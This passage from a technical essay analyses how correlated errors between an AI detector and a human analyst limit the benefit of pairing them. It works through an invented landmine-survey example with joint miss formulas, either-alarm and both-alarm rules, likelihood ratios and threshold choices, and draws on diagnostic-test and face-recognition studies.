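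The average miss rate can therefore be a bad guide to what to pair with the AI. Alone, the analyst with the opposite weakness misses 22 percent of mines, while the second detector with the AI's own miss rates misses 15.5 percent. But pairing the analyst with the AI leaves 1.9 percent of mines missed by both, compared with 5.0 percent for the second detector. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a mammogram algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful even if it is much worse at detecting most others.

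Working separately does not by itself produce such a partner. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between diversity in how teams work, in the programs they write and in the inputs on which those programs fail. A pair benefits only if its members fail on different inputs, and different working methods only make this more likely. Two teams that never communicate still face the same hard inputs, and they may have learned from the same textbooks and have the same blind spots. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does "Diversity" in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, show that shared blind spots are compatible with conditional independence, because they appear in the formula as inputs that are difficult for both teams.

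A person and a neural network differ much more in how they work than two teams of programmers do. But when both examine the same drone photograph, leaves over a mine make it harder for both to detect. Training can also link their errors. If analysts labelled the AI's training images, any mines they overlooked were labelled as empty ground, and the AI may have learned to classify similar mines as clear.

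An organisation that wants negative covariance has to design for it. Software engineers call this *forced diversity* and may, for example, require teams to use different algorithms. In mine detection, engineers could train the AI specifically on the kinds of mine that analysts tend to miss. They could also give one detector a sensor that does not depend on a clear view of the ground, such as the magnetometer in the Ukrainian trial. Such measures help to the extent that they make one detector's hard cases easier for the other.

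Complete separation of teams can also have a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family of aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini treat this as a trade-off. Contact between teams may make their programs' failures more alike and still reduce joint failures, if it makes each program reliable enough.

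### Multiplying a 20 percent and a 40 percent failure rate

The product of averages still appears in arguments for human–AI teams. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to a benchmark whose developers judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified hazards with more than 70 percent accuracy. Radpour objects that the relevant figure is how often the human and the AI both miss a hazard. In a hypothetical case, a person finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI finds 60 percent, and Radpour puts their joint failure rate at 8 percent (0.20 × 0.40). With a better AI that finds 70 percent, the rate falls to 6 percent. If the person is tired and finds only half the hazards, the rate with the better AI is 15 percent.

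Radpour is right that an AI too weak to work alone may still be useful as a second check. But the figure of 8 percent needs several assumptions:

- **Difficulty:** the hazards that the person tends to miss are, on average, no harder for the AI than other hazards, so the covariance is zero. No correlation remains among hazards of the same kind either.
- **Same hazards:** both failure rates describe the same mix of hazards. A rate from benchmark questions and a rate from a working laboratory would not meet this requirement.
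- **Unchanged behaviour:** the person still misses 20 percent when the AI is present, and acts on every correct warning.

If the person misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 40 percent, the share missed by both can be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. At 20 percent, the AI catches none of the hazards the person misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the hazards are obvious and half are hidden. The person misses 5 percent of the obvious ones and 35 percent of the hidden ones, and the AI misses 15 and 65 percent. The averages are still 20 and 40 percent, but if errors are independent within each group, the share missed by both is about 12 percent. The AI then catches about two-fifths of the hazards the person misses, instead of the three-fifths implied by multiplying the two average miss rates.

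Radpour expects little correlation because people get tired, lose concentration and become used to danger, while an AI does not. This is a good argument about fatigue. If the AI's miss rate is the same on the day and night shifts, the difference between shifts adds nothing to the covariance, however much worse people do at night. But the person and the AI still face the same hazards, and some, such as a build-up of static electricity, may be hard for both to notice.

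Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. This supports the claim that a pair can do better than a person alone, but it does not show that the errors were independent. Testing independence would also require the AI's own error rate and a record of which cases the person and the AI each got wrong. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to a wrong AI, and wants future benchmarks to measure error correlation. Benchmark developers would have to give people and AI models the same hazards and record their answers to each one.

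## Errors that remain correlated within a condition

The joint miss rate of 0.0635 in the invented example assumes that the AI and the analyst miss mines independently on obscured ground. They probably would not, because "obscured" covers everything from a mine with a leaf across it to a mine under a bush, and both are more likely to miss the one under the bush. Conditional independence holds only if the recorded conditions capture everything that makes a mine harder for both to detect.

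### Why errors still coincide

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the mines on obscured ground lie under thin cover and half under thick cover, but the survey team records only "obscured". The AI misses 10 percent of the mines under thin cover and 70 percent of those under thick cover, while the analyst misses 25 and 75 percent. Their average miss rates on obscured ground are still 40 and 50 percent. Even if their errors are independent at each level of cover, both miss the same mine 27.5 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. The difference arises because both miss more mines under thick cover, just as both miss more on obscured ground than on clear ground. If the team recorded the thickness of the cover, the errors would be uncorrelated within each recorded condition.

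Medical statisticians face the same problem with pairs of diagnostic tests. *Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves* compares ultrasound with a clinical signs score, and explains that if the two tests' results remain dependent once disease status is known, some other hidden variable must affect both.

Hidden variables of this kind are more likely when both detectors use the same image. If glare covers one corner of a drone photograph, neither the AI nor the analyst can see a mine there. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, conditional independence is tenable only for tests that rest on different biology, such as inspecting tissue by eye and testing for a germ's genetic material. According to *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, tests based on similar principles tend to agree more when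 they are wrong, and negative dependence between them is very unlikely. An AI and an analyst who both judge shape and colour in the same photograph are more like two similar tests than two different ones.

Some mines also look like their surroundings even in a perfect photograph. A mine the size and colour of the local stones gives both detectors weak evidence, and a stone shaped like a mine can cause both to raise a false alarm.

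Finally, the AI can inherit oversights from the people who labelled its training images. An analyst who was not a labeller may still share those oversights, for example if the analyst and the labellers trained with the same manuals. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) names shared training data as one likely reason people and AI models err together, but does not measure its effect.

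### The joint miss formula

Whatever the cause, the error correlation, r, measures how strongly misses coincide. Within one condition, where the AI's miss rate is m and the analyst's is h, its formula from the previous section rearranges to

joint miss rate = mh + r√(m(1 − m)h(1 − h))

The second term is the excess over independence. With r = 0.3 in both conditions, the joint miss rate in the running example rises from 0.0635 to 0.099.

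| Invented example | Joint miss rate, r = 0 | Joint miss rate, r = 0.3 | Highest possible | Share of the AI's misses that the analyst also misses, r = 0 | The same share, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 10% | 49% |
| Obscured | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.40 | 50% | 68% |
| Average | 0.0635 | 0.099 | 0.155 | 41% | 64% |

On clear ground, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses almost five times as common as they would be with no correlation. The analyst misses only a tenth of all mines there, but about half of those that the AI has missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule that, under positive dependence, the second test is less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed. An organisation wants a second detector to catch those cases. Over the whole field, the analyst catches 59 percent of the AI's misses if r is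 0, and 36 percent if r is 0.3.

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual miss rates, because a mine counts as a joint miss only if both the AI and the human miss it. In this example, the AI has the smaller miss rate in both conditions, so the average joint miss rate is at most the AI's average, 0.155.

This ceiling also limits r. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the error rates of two tests restrict how strongly their results can be correlated. r cannot be above 0.69 on clear ground or above 0.82 on obscured ground. It can reach 1 only if both detectors have the same miss rate. If an engineer entered r = 0.8 for clear ground, the formula would return a joint miss rate of 0.057, which is impossible because the AI's miss rate is only 0.05. The joint miss rate also cannot fall below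 zero, so r on clear ground cannot be lower than about −0.08.

An organisation that does not know r but can rule out negative dependence still knows that the joint miss rate lies between 0.0635 and 0.155. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* represents "moderate" dependence in its simulations by a covariance halfway between zero and the maximum, which would put the joint miss rate here at 0.109. The halfway point is a convention for simulations, and the true value has to come from data on both detectors. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another, and researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics.

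The same formula works for false alarms, but with a separate value of r, because leaves that hide mines from both detectors do not necessarily cause the same false alarms in both.

### Combining graded evidence

So far, each detector has given only a yes or no. But an AI also produces a score, and an analyst can rate how suspicious a tile looks. If the organisation combines these scores before setting a threshold, the relevant quantity is the *evidence correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between the two detectors' scores among tiles of one kind, either all mined or all empty. Chakraborty's *Bivariate models* describes a model of this type for two readings of the same medical images. It allows different correlations for cases with and without disease, but using a single ρ for both keeps the mathematics simple.

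If each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the best weighted sum of the two scores has a sensitivity index d′ given by

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the detectors' own values. For two equally good detectors, the result is easy to check. Adding their scores doubles the distance between the average for mined tiles and the average for empty ones. The variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ, because shared noise adds up instead of partly cancelling. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation shows that combination multiplies d′ by √(2/(1 + ρ)). This factor is 1.41 for ρ = 0, 1.15 for ρ = 0.5 and 1 for ρ = 1, when the second score merely repeats the first.

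On obscured ground in the running example, d′ is 1.09 for the AI and 1.04 for the analyst. Combining their scores gives a d′ of 1.51 if ρ is 0, but only 1.23 if ρ is 0.5. With false alarms held at the AI's rate of 20 percent, the miss rate falls from the AI's 40 percent to 25 percent if ρ is 0 and to 35 percent if ρ is 0.5.

The error correlation r depends on the thresholds and the difficulty as well as on the evidence correlation ρ. In this model, ρ = 0.46 gives r = 0.30 at the error rates for obscured ground and r = 0.20 at those for clear ground. An r measured at one pair of thresholds is therefore unsafe to reuse after either threshold changes.

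The theory also covers more than two sources of evidence. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) applies it to six features of images that may contain a camouflaged target. Edge strength at a scale of two pixels was the most useful feature, especially once the calculation allowed for correlations among the six.

Bell curves may poorly describe targets that a detector cannot see. Chakraborty also describes a variant in which some diseased cases look exactly like healthy ones in one reading or both, but he assumes that disease hidden in one reading is no more likely to be hidden in the other. In his illustration, disease is invisible in 50 percent of diseased cases in the first reading and 40 percent in the second, so both miss it in 20 percent. If both detectors used the same photograph, that figure could be as high as 40 percent.

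### Negative weights for a weaker detector

The best weight for the weaker detector's score is proportional to d₂ − ρd₁, where d₁ is the stronger detector's d′ and d₂ is the weaker detector's. This weight shrinks as ρ increases and reaches zero when ρ equals d₂/d₁, which is a low threshold when one detector is much better than the other. Above that threshold, the weight is negative, so the best rule subtracts the weaker detector's score.

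In a hypothetical example, a strong detector has d′ = 3 and a weak one has d′ = 1. If the within-condition correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, their combined d′ is 3.16. At ρ = 1/3, the weak detector adds nothing and the combined d′ is 3. At ρ = 0.8, the combined d′ is 3.80, well above the value for independent evidence.

Subtraction helps because the weak detector's score then carries more information about the shared noise than about the mine. Suppose dark, uneven soil raises both detectors' scores whether or not a mine is present. If the weak detector responds mostly to the soil, subtracting part of its score removes some of the soil's effect from the strong detector's score.

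Physicists see this effect when they combine measurements of one quantity. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of the best weighted average of two measurements. Replacing each uncertainty with 1/d′ turns it into the formula for d′². Lista warns that the correlation must be known accurately when a weight is negative. Assuming the highest possible correlation is then no longer cautious.

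In the example, if an engineer sets the weights for ρ = 0.8 but the true value is 0.2, the combined d′ is 2.2 instead of the expected 3.8. The strong detector alone would do better, with a d′ of 3. A negative weight on the weak detector would also be hard to defend in mine detection, because a higher suspicion rating from the analyst would lower the combined score for a tile. Setting that weight to zero gives up some theoretical benefit but avoids both problems.

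### Experiments with shared and separate information

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, directly varied whether the information available to a human and an automated alarm was fully dependent, partly independent or independent. Participants worked with the alarm to watch a system for abnormal states while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The more dependent the information was, the worse the human and alarm together could tell abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information was more dependent, which they thought was probably closer to real life.

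The direction of this result agrees with the formula for detectors of similar ability. But the participants worked alongside the alarm, so the result may also reflect how they responded to it. The size of the effect therefore need not match a model of two separate detectors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated the evidence correlation between people and AI models that did not see each other's answers. They distorted 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as boats and bears, each at four levels of noise. The 145 participants named the object and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

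At the lowest level of noise, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. All these images had the same amount of added noise, so differences in noise cannot explain the correlations. Some of the same images were still hard for both a person and a network, but much less consistently than for two people.

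If these correlations held for two equally good mine detectors, pairing a human with an AI would raise d′ by about 20 percent, while pairing two humans would raise it by about 8 percent. An AI would need only about 79 percent of the analyst's d′ to be as good a partner as a second, equally skilled analyst. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that pairing a person with a less accurate network can work better than pairing two people. But AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always make a better partner than a second human, and mixed pairs did best only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences.

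In this study, "complementarity" means that a human–AI pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of networks, while most other researchers use the word to mean that the pair beats its better member. The experiment also shows that graded evidence helps. At the highest noise level, combining only the human's and network's answers identified 63.6 percent of the objects, and adding the confidence of both raised this to 72.2 percent.

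If ρ were 0.4 in both conditions of the running example, the joint miss rate would be about 0.090, compared with 0.0635 under independence. This only illustrates the possible scale of the effect, because naming everyday objects differs from finding mines and all five networks are designs from 2017 or earlier. A current detector's errors could be more or less correlated with people's.

### Reviewing face-recognition errors

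Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied a task in which the main danger is a joint false alarm. A face-recognition algorithm compares two photographs and reports a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. If it reports a match between photographs of different people and a human reviewer accepts it, an impostor may get through a checkpoint.

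The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on almost nine million comparisons and selected pairs of strangers that the algorithms scored as very similar. For each algorithm, they took three pairs from each of three score intervals. One interval covered scores exceeded by between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons of strangers, and a higher one covered scores exceeded by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine of these pairs and three pairs that showed the same person. The reviewers did not see the algorithm's answer, so copying cannot explain any errors they shared with it.

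Reviewers judged 8.5 percent of the pairs of different people in the lower score interval to be the same person, compared with 21 percent in the higher one. Their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. If human errors were unrelated to the algorithms' scores, the two percentages would be about the same. All the photographs were of high quality, with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds, so the reviewers and the algorithms probably both made errors because the faces looked alike.

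Edakoth and colleagues do not calculate an error correlation, which would also require knowing how often reviewers wrongly accept strangers whom the algorithms reject. They report that reviewers had more trouble with some algorithms' errors than with others', even though the algorithms had similar accuracy. In the higher interval, d′ was 1.44 for one algorithm and 1.06 for another. This difference would be useful for choosing an algorithm, but each figure is based on only three pairs of strangers, so different faces might change the ranking.

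According to the study, stricter security settings make human oversight harder. Each remaining error is harder for a reviewer to catch, but there are far fewer of them. Among a million comparisons of strangers, about 900 would fall in the lower interval and 9 in the higher one. At the measured rates, reviewers would accept about 77 of the 900 and 2 of the 9. Both acceptance counts are probably too high, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each interval. A strict setting is therefore not worse overall, even though correlation makes the reviewer less useful there.

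### Is there a correlation above which combination cannot help?

Guo and colleagues claim to prove that once the correlation between two detectors' errors reaches a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better detector alone. For two equally accurate detectors, they put this value at roughly the accuracy of each. In their example, two radiologists who are each right 75 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.80, cannot improve their accuracy by combining their judgments.

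The theorem conflicts with the model behind it. Guo and colleagues assume bell curves of equal spread, and a confidence that always rises with the score, so a rule that uses confidence has access to all the graded evidence. For equal detectors, that evidence raises d′ by the factor √(2/(1 + ρ)), which is greater than 1 for every ρ below 1. Suppose that half the cases contain a target and the two kinds of error are equally serious. The best accuracy that two 75 percent detectors can reach is then:

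| Error correlation, r | Evidence correlation, ρ | Best combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.62 | 77.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 75.2% |

The benefit shrinks steadily and is tiny at 0.80, but it does not reach zero at any critical value below 1.

The gap in the argument concerns cases where the two detectors disagree. In each of these cases one detector must be right, and a rule improves on the better detector if it picks the right one more often than the better detector is right. Equal detectors are each right in half of their disagreements, so the rule only has to pick correctly more than half the time. According to the proof, the best rule's success rate falls to one half only as the error correlation approaches 1, so the critical value for equal detectors should be 1.

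Other formulas in the preprint have similar problems. Its general expression for the critical value gives 2.25 for two detectors with 75 percent accuracy, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the expression is exact only for detectors with accuracy close to chance, and they refer to an extended version for more accurate detectors. However, they still apply the simpler version to detectors with 75 and 80 percent accuracy. Their formula for the best team accuracy gives 96 percent for two independent detectors with 75 percent accuracy, but the maximum under the model is 83 percent.

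A narrower version of the claim does hold for detectors of unequal ability. When the evidence correlation ρ equals the ratio of their abilities, d₂/d₁, the weaker detector adds nothing. Above that value, it can help only if its score has a negative weight, so if an organisation does not use negative weights, no weighted sum of the scores will beat the stronger detector. This limit disappears when the abilities are equal.

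Guo and colleagues also tested their threshold on 4,000 human–AI pairs from the data of Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below it gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3 (95 percent confidence interval −0.2 to 0.8). This supports their advice to look for partners with less correlated errors. The more correlated pairs may still gain slightly, because the interval includes gains like the 0.2 points in the radiologists' case. A gain that small would rarely justify an organisation paying for a second detector.

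## Rules for combining two answers

The AI and the analyst can give four pairs of answers about a tile, and an organisation needs a rule that turns each pair into one decision. Ten of the 16 possible rules are absurd, because an additional alarm can change their decision from "flag" to "clear". *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a review of how engineers combine sensors such as radar and sonar, shows that the best rule never does this if errors are independent. Four of the remaining six rules are flagging everything, flagging nothing, following the AI and following the analyst. The other two are the *either-alarm rule*, which flags a tile if at least one detector does, and the *both-alarm rule*, which flags it only if both do.

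The either-alarm and both-alarm rules give different results only on tiles that one detector flags and the other passes.

### Misses and false alarms under each rule

Within one condition, m and h are again the miss rates of the AI and the analyst, and f and g are their false-alarm rates. The either-alarm rule's miss rate is the joint miss rate, and the rule avoids a false alarm only when both detectors correctly pass an empty tile. If their errors are independent, this gives

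miss rate = mh

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

The both-alarm rule finds a mine only when both detectors flag it, and it raises a false alarm only when both do:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − h)

false-alarm rate = fg

As with joint misses, the calculation has to come first in each condition and the averaging afterwards.

| Invented example | Misses, clear | Misses, obscured | Misses, average | False alarms, clear | False alarms, obscured | False alarms, average |
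|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5% | 40% | 15.5% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Analyst alone | 10% | 50% | 22% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Either-alarm rule | 0.5% | 20% | 6.35% | 14.5% | 32% | 19.75% |
| Both-alarm rule | 14.5% | 70% | 31.15% | 0.5% | 3% | 1.25% |

The miss rates of the two rules add up to 37.5 percent, the same as the sum of the AI's and the analyst's own miss rates. The sums match because a mine that both detectors miss counts as a miss under each rule, while a mine that only one of them misses counts as a miss only under the both-alarm rule. The two rules' false-alarm rates also have the same sum as the detectors' own, 21 percent. Both equalities hold whether or not the errors are independent.

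### How correlation changes the two rules

The two rules' miss rates have a fixed sum, so a correlation that raises the either-alarm rule's miss rate lowers the both-alarm rule's miss rate by the same amount. In the invented example, the error correlation of 0.3 raises the either-alarm rule's miss rate from 6.35 to 9.9 percent. The same correlation on empty tiles raises the both-alarm rule's false-alarm rate from 1.25 to 3.9 percent. Each rule therefore gives less protection against the type of error an organisation would choose it to reduce.

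Each rule's other error rate improves because the pair now behaves more like a single detector. False alarms under the either-alarm rule fall from 19.75 to 17.1 percent, and misses under the both-alarm rule fall from 31.15 to 27.6 percent.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for traces of blood twice. Ten of them had colorectal cancer. The first test flagged nine of the ten, along with 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If a second test had the same error rates and made independent errors, the either-alarm rule would find 99 percent of cancers and wrongly flag 18.9 percent of the other patients. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two tests' errors, those figures would be 92.2 and 12.2 percent.

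In fact, the second test did not find the missing cancer, and it added 48 false alarms. The either-alarm rule therefore found 90 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 13.6 percent of the other patients. Ten cancers are too few to say much about misses, but there were enough false alarms to be informative. Of the patients without cancer, 63 tested positive both times, whereas multiplying the two false-alarm rates predicts about 11. A both-alarm rule would have produced almost six times as many false alarms as the independence assumption predicts. But this was the same test used twice, so its errors probably coincide more than those of an AI and a person would.

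### 10,000 tiles at 1 percent prevalence

The work a rule creates and the number of mines it misses depend on how many tiles hold mines as well as on error rates. To calculate both, we return to independent errors and assume that 100 of 10,000 tiles hold a mine.

| Invented example | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-alarm rule | 94 | 6 | 1,955 | 4.6% |
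| AI alone | 85 | 16 | 1,287 | 6.2% |
| Analyst alone | 78 | 22 | 792 | 9.0% |
| Both-alarm rule | 69 | 31 | 124 | 36% |

(Rounding makes the AI's mines add up to 101.)

Most flags are wrong even under the both-alarm rule, which flags only one empty tile in 80. If mines were ten times rarer, about 5 percent of its flags would be right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that automated warnings of dangerous conditions often have the same problem, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

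The choice between the two rules comes down to the tiles on which the detectors disagree. In this example, there are about 1,856 such tiles, of which 25 hold a mine. Flagging them all prevents 24.8 misses and adds 1,831.5 false alarms, or about 74 false alarms for each extra mine found. The either-alarm rule is therefore cheaper than the both-alarm rule if a missed mine costs more than 74 times as much as a false alarm. In general, the break-even cost ratio is

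(1 − p)/p × (increase in false-alarm rate / decrease in miss rate)

where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the break-even ratio falls to about 7. The costs in this comparison are differences between a wrong decision and the right one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, define them in this way when they calculate the best threshold. The cost of a false alarm is then what a clearance team spends on an empty tile beyond what it would have cost to pass the tile correctly.

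In this example, following one detector and ignoring the other is rarely the best rule. Following the analyst alone has the lowest cost only when the cost ratio is between about 73 and 74, and following the AI alone never has the lowest cost.

### Likelihood ratios by condition

Neither alarm rule uses the fact that the detectors are much more reliable on clear ground. A better rule weighs each pair of answers by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the pair is if the tile holds a mine than if it does not. Bayes' theorem then gives

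odds of a mine after the answers = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a probability of 1 percent. If q is the probability of a mine after the answers, passing the tile costs q × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the detectors' errors are independent, the ratio for a pair of answers is the product of the two detectors' ratios. An alarm from the AI on clear ground has a ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and an alarm from the analyst has a ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, so two alarms multiply the odds by 171. If neither raises an alarm, the ratios are 0.05/0.90 for the AI and 0.10/0.95 for the analyst, which together divide the odds by 171. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the usual form of the rule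 in engineering. Viswanathan and Varshney trace this form to a 1986 paper by Chair and Varshney. The system gives each detector's answer a weight that depends on that detector's miss and false-alarm rates, and it flags the case if the weighted sum is high enough.

| Invented example | Likelihood ratio, clear | Chance of a mine, clear | Likelihood ratio, obscured | Chance of a mine, obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
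| Both flag the tile | 171 | 63% | 10 | 9.2% |
| Only the AI flags it | 1 | 1.0% | 1.76 | 1.8% |
| Only the analyst flags it | 1 | 1.0% | 1.67 | 1.7% |
| Neither flags it | 1/171 | 0.006% | 1/3.4 | 0.30% |

The chances are based on a prevalence of 1 percent in both conditions. If obscured ground were more heavily mined, the starting odds would differ as well.

On clear ground, about one in 17,000 tiles that neither detector flags still holds a mine. On obscured ground, the risk is about one in 340, or 50 times higher. When the detectors disagree about a tile on clear ground, the probability that it holds a mine is the same as it was before either answered, because one detector's alarm exactly offsets the other's failure to flag the tile. This happens only because the two detectors have the same d′ there and each one's miss rate equals the other's false-alarm rate.

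A rule that ignores conditions has to use ratios calculated from the average rates. Those ratios are 55 for two alarms and 1/12.6 for none. An organisation using them would put the chance of a mine after two alarms at 36 percent everywhere, when it is 63 percent on clear ground and 9 percent on obscured ground. After no alarms, it would underestimate the chance of a mine on obscured ground and overestimate it on clear ground.

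These misreadings lead to worse decisions. If a miss is weighted 75 times as heavily as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio rule flags disagreements on obscured tiles but not on clear ones. It finds 84 mines with 985 false alarms, and its weighted error total is about 10 percent lower than under the either-alarm rule. Fanshawe and colleagues describe another compromise between the two alarm rules, in which a random share of the disagreements is flagged. In this example, finding 84 mines that way would take about 1,230 false alarms. It would also treat tiles with identical evidence differently, an objection they raise in the case of patients.

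When a miss is weighted 500 times as heavily as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio rule flags every obscured tile, even those that neither detector flagged. In practice, the organisation would treat obscured ground as not yet surveyed. A rule based on average rates would pass obscured tiles that neither detector flagged until the weighting reached about 1,250 to 1.

The better rule requires a record of each tile's condition, such as the vegetation maps of Baur and colleagues. It also requires a rough estimate of the remaining correlation between errors, because correlated errors make agreement less informative. With an error correlation of 0.3, two alarms on clear ground multiply the odds of a mine by 36 instead of 171, and two silent detectors on obscured ground divide them by 2.6 instead of 3.4. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam,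 Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the weighted-sum rule to correlated answers. The extended rule is the same as the original when all the correlations are zero.

### When the analyst sees only flagged tiles

So far the analyst has judged all 10,000 tiles. If the analyst instead sees only the tiles the AI flags, the workload falls to about 1,372. A tile then stays flagged only if the analyst also flags it, which is the both-alarm rule. If the analyst judges those tiles just as before, the pair again finds 69 mines and raises 124 false alarms.

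The AI missed about half of the 31 undiscovered mines, and the analyst rejected correct flags for the rest. Training the analyst can reduce only these rejections. Even a perfect analyst would leave 15.5 percent of all mines undiscovered, and 40 percent of the mines on obscured ground, because nobody looks at the tiles that the AI fails to flag. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about medical tests given in sequence, where a false negative on the first test keeps a patient from receiving the second, however good the second is.

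The analyst might judge the tiles differently than before. Mines make up 6 percent of the flagged tiles instead of 1 percent, and the analyst knows that the AI has flagged every one of them. Either fact could make the analyst more willing to confirm a mine. The analyst would then confirm some of the correct flags they now reject, but would also raise more false alarms and would still miss the mines that the AI didn't flag.

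If the analyst instead checked only the tiles that the AI did not flag, and all the AI's flags were accepted, the pair would follow the either-alarm rule. The analyst would have to check about 8,628 tiles, so this version would save little work.

Engineers usually use the term "serial arrangement" differently, to mean that the second detector examines every case and also receives the first one's answer. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that with two detectors and independent evidence, the best arrangement of this kind is at least as good as the best fixed rule for combining separate answers. This is because the second detector could always reach its own answer first and then apply the fixed rule. The proof assumes that the second detector uses the first one's answer perfectly, which people often fail to do.

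### Setting the AI's threshold for the pair

When the analyst sees only the AI's flags, nobody can recover the cases the AI misses, so an obvious remedy is to lower the AI's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the general case, in which an automatic monitor in a setting such as a cockpit, power plant or automated factory alerts an operator, who checks the data and confirms or rejects the warning. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best detection and false-alarm rates for the monitor itself, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the human and machine together.

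The clear tiles of the invented example show why. If one tile in 100 again holds a mine and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold for the AI alone is the midpoint, 1.46. When the analyst checks every flag, however, a false alarm does harm only if the analyst wrongly confirms it (5 percent of the time), and a correct flag helps only if the analyst confirms it (90 percent of the time). Relative to its correct flags, the AI's false alarms therefore matter one-eighteenth as much as they would if it worked alone. The best threshold falls by ln(18)/d′, or 0.99, to 0.48.

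Under the either-alarm rule, the threshold should move the other way. The AI's correct flags now help only with the 10 percent of mines the analyst misses, while its false alarms add to the total whenever they fall on the 95 percent of empty tiles the analyst passes.

| Invented example, clear tiles only | Best AI threshold | AI misses | AI false alarms | Pair's misses | Pair's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
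| AI alone | 1.46 | 7.2% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Analyst checks the AI's flags | 0.48 | 0.7% | 32% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Either-alarm rule | 2.23 | 24% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 6.2% |

If the engineer left the threshold at 1.46 for an analyst who checks flags, the pair would miss 16.5 percent of the mines and raise false alarms on 0.4 percent of empty tiles. Lowering the threshold to 0.48 cuts the total cost of errors by about 27 percent. At that setting the AI wrongly flags a third of the empty ground, so it would look bad if tested alone, but it works better with this analyst.

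This calculation keeps the analyst's own threshold fixed, but the best value of each threshold depends on the other. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that a designer has to solve for the two together, as do Viswanathan and Varshney. According to Viswanathan and Varshney, even two identical sensors should sometimes use different thresholds.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst works equally well however many tiles arrive. At the lower threshold, the AI sends the analyst about 3,240 of every 10,000 clear tiles instead of about 800. Sorkin and Woods found that performance depends heavily on how the operator's way of monitoring interacts with the machine's threshold, and they recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, interpret this analysis as showing that the pair can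 outperform the human alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is relatively low, which is an argument for a higher threshold. Designers tend to choose a low threshold because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false, and operators may then start to ignore alarms.

A low threshold is therefore right only if the analyst stays accurate under the heavier workload. In the invented example, the entire benefit of the lower threshold would disappear if reviewing four times as many tiles raised the analyst's miss rate on clear ground from 10 to about 15 percent.

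## Modelling a human who sees the AI's output

So far, the analyst has had one miss rate in each condition, the rate when working alone. An analyst who can see the AI's output has two in each condition, one for mines the AI marked and one for mines it missed. A mark can draw attention to a mine the analyst would have overlooked, and an unmarked tile can encourage them to stop searching early. The fixed rules for combining answers also no longer apply, because the analyst makes the final decision and can reject any mark.

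### The intended procedure

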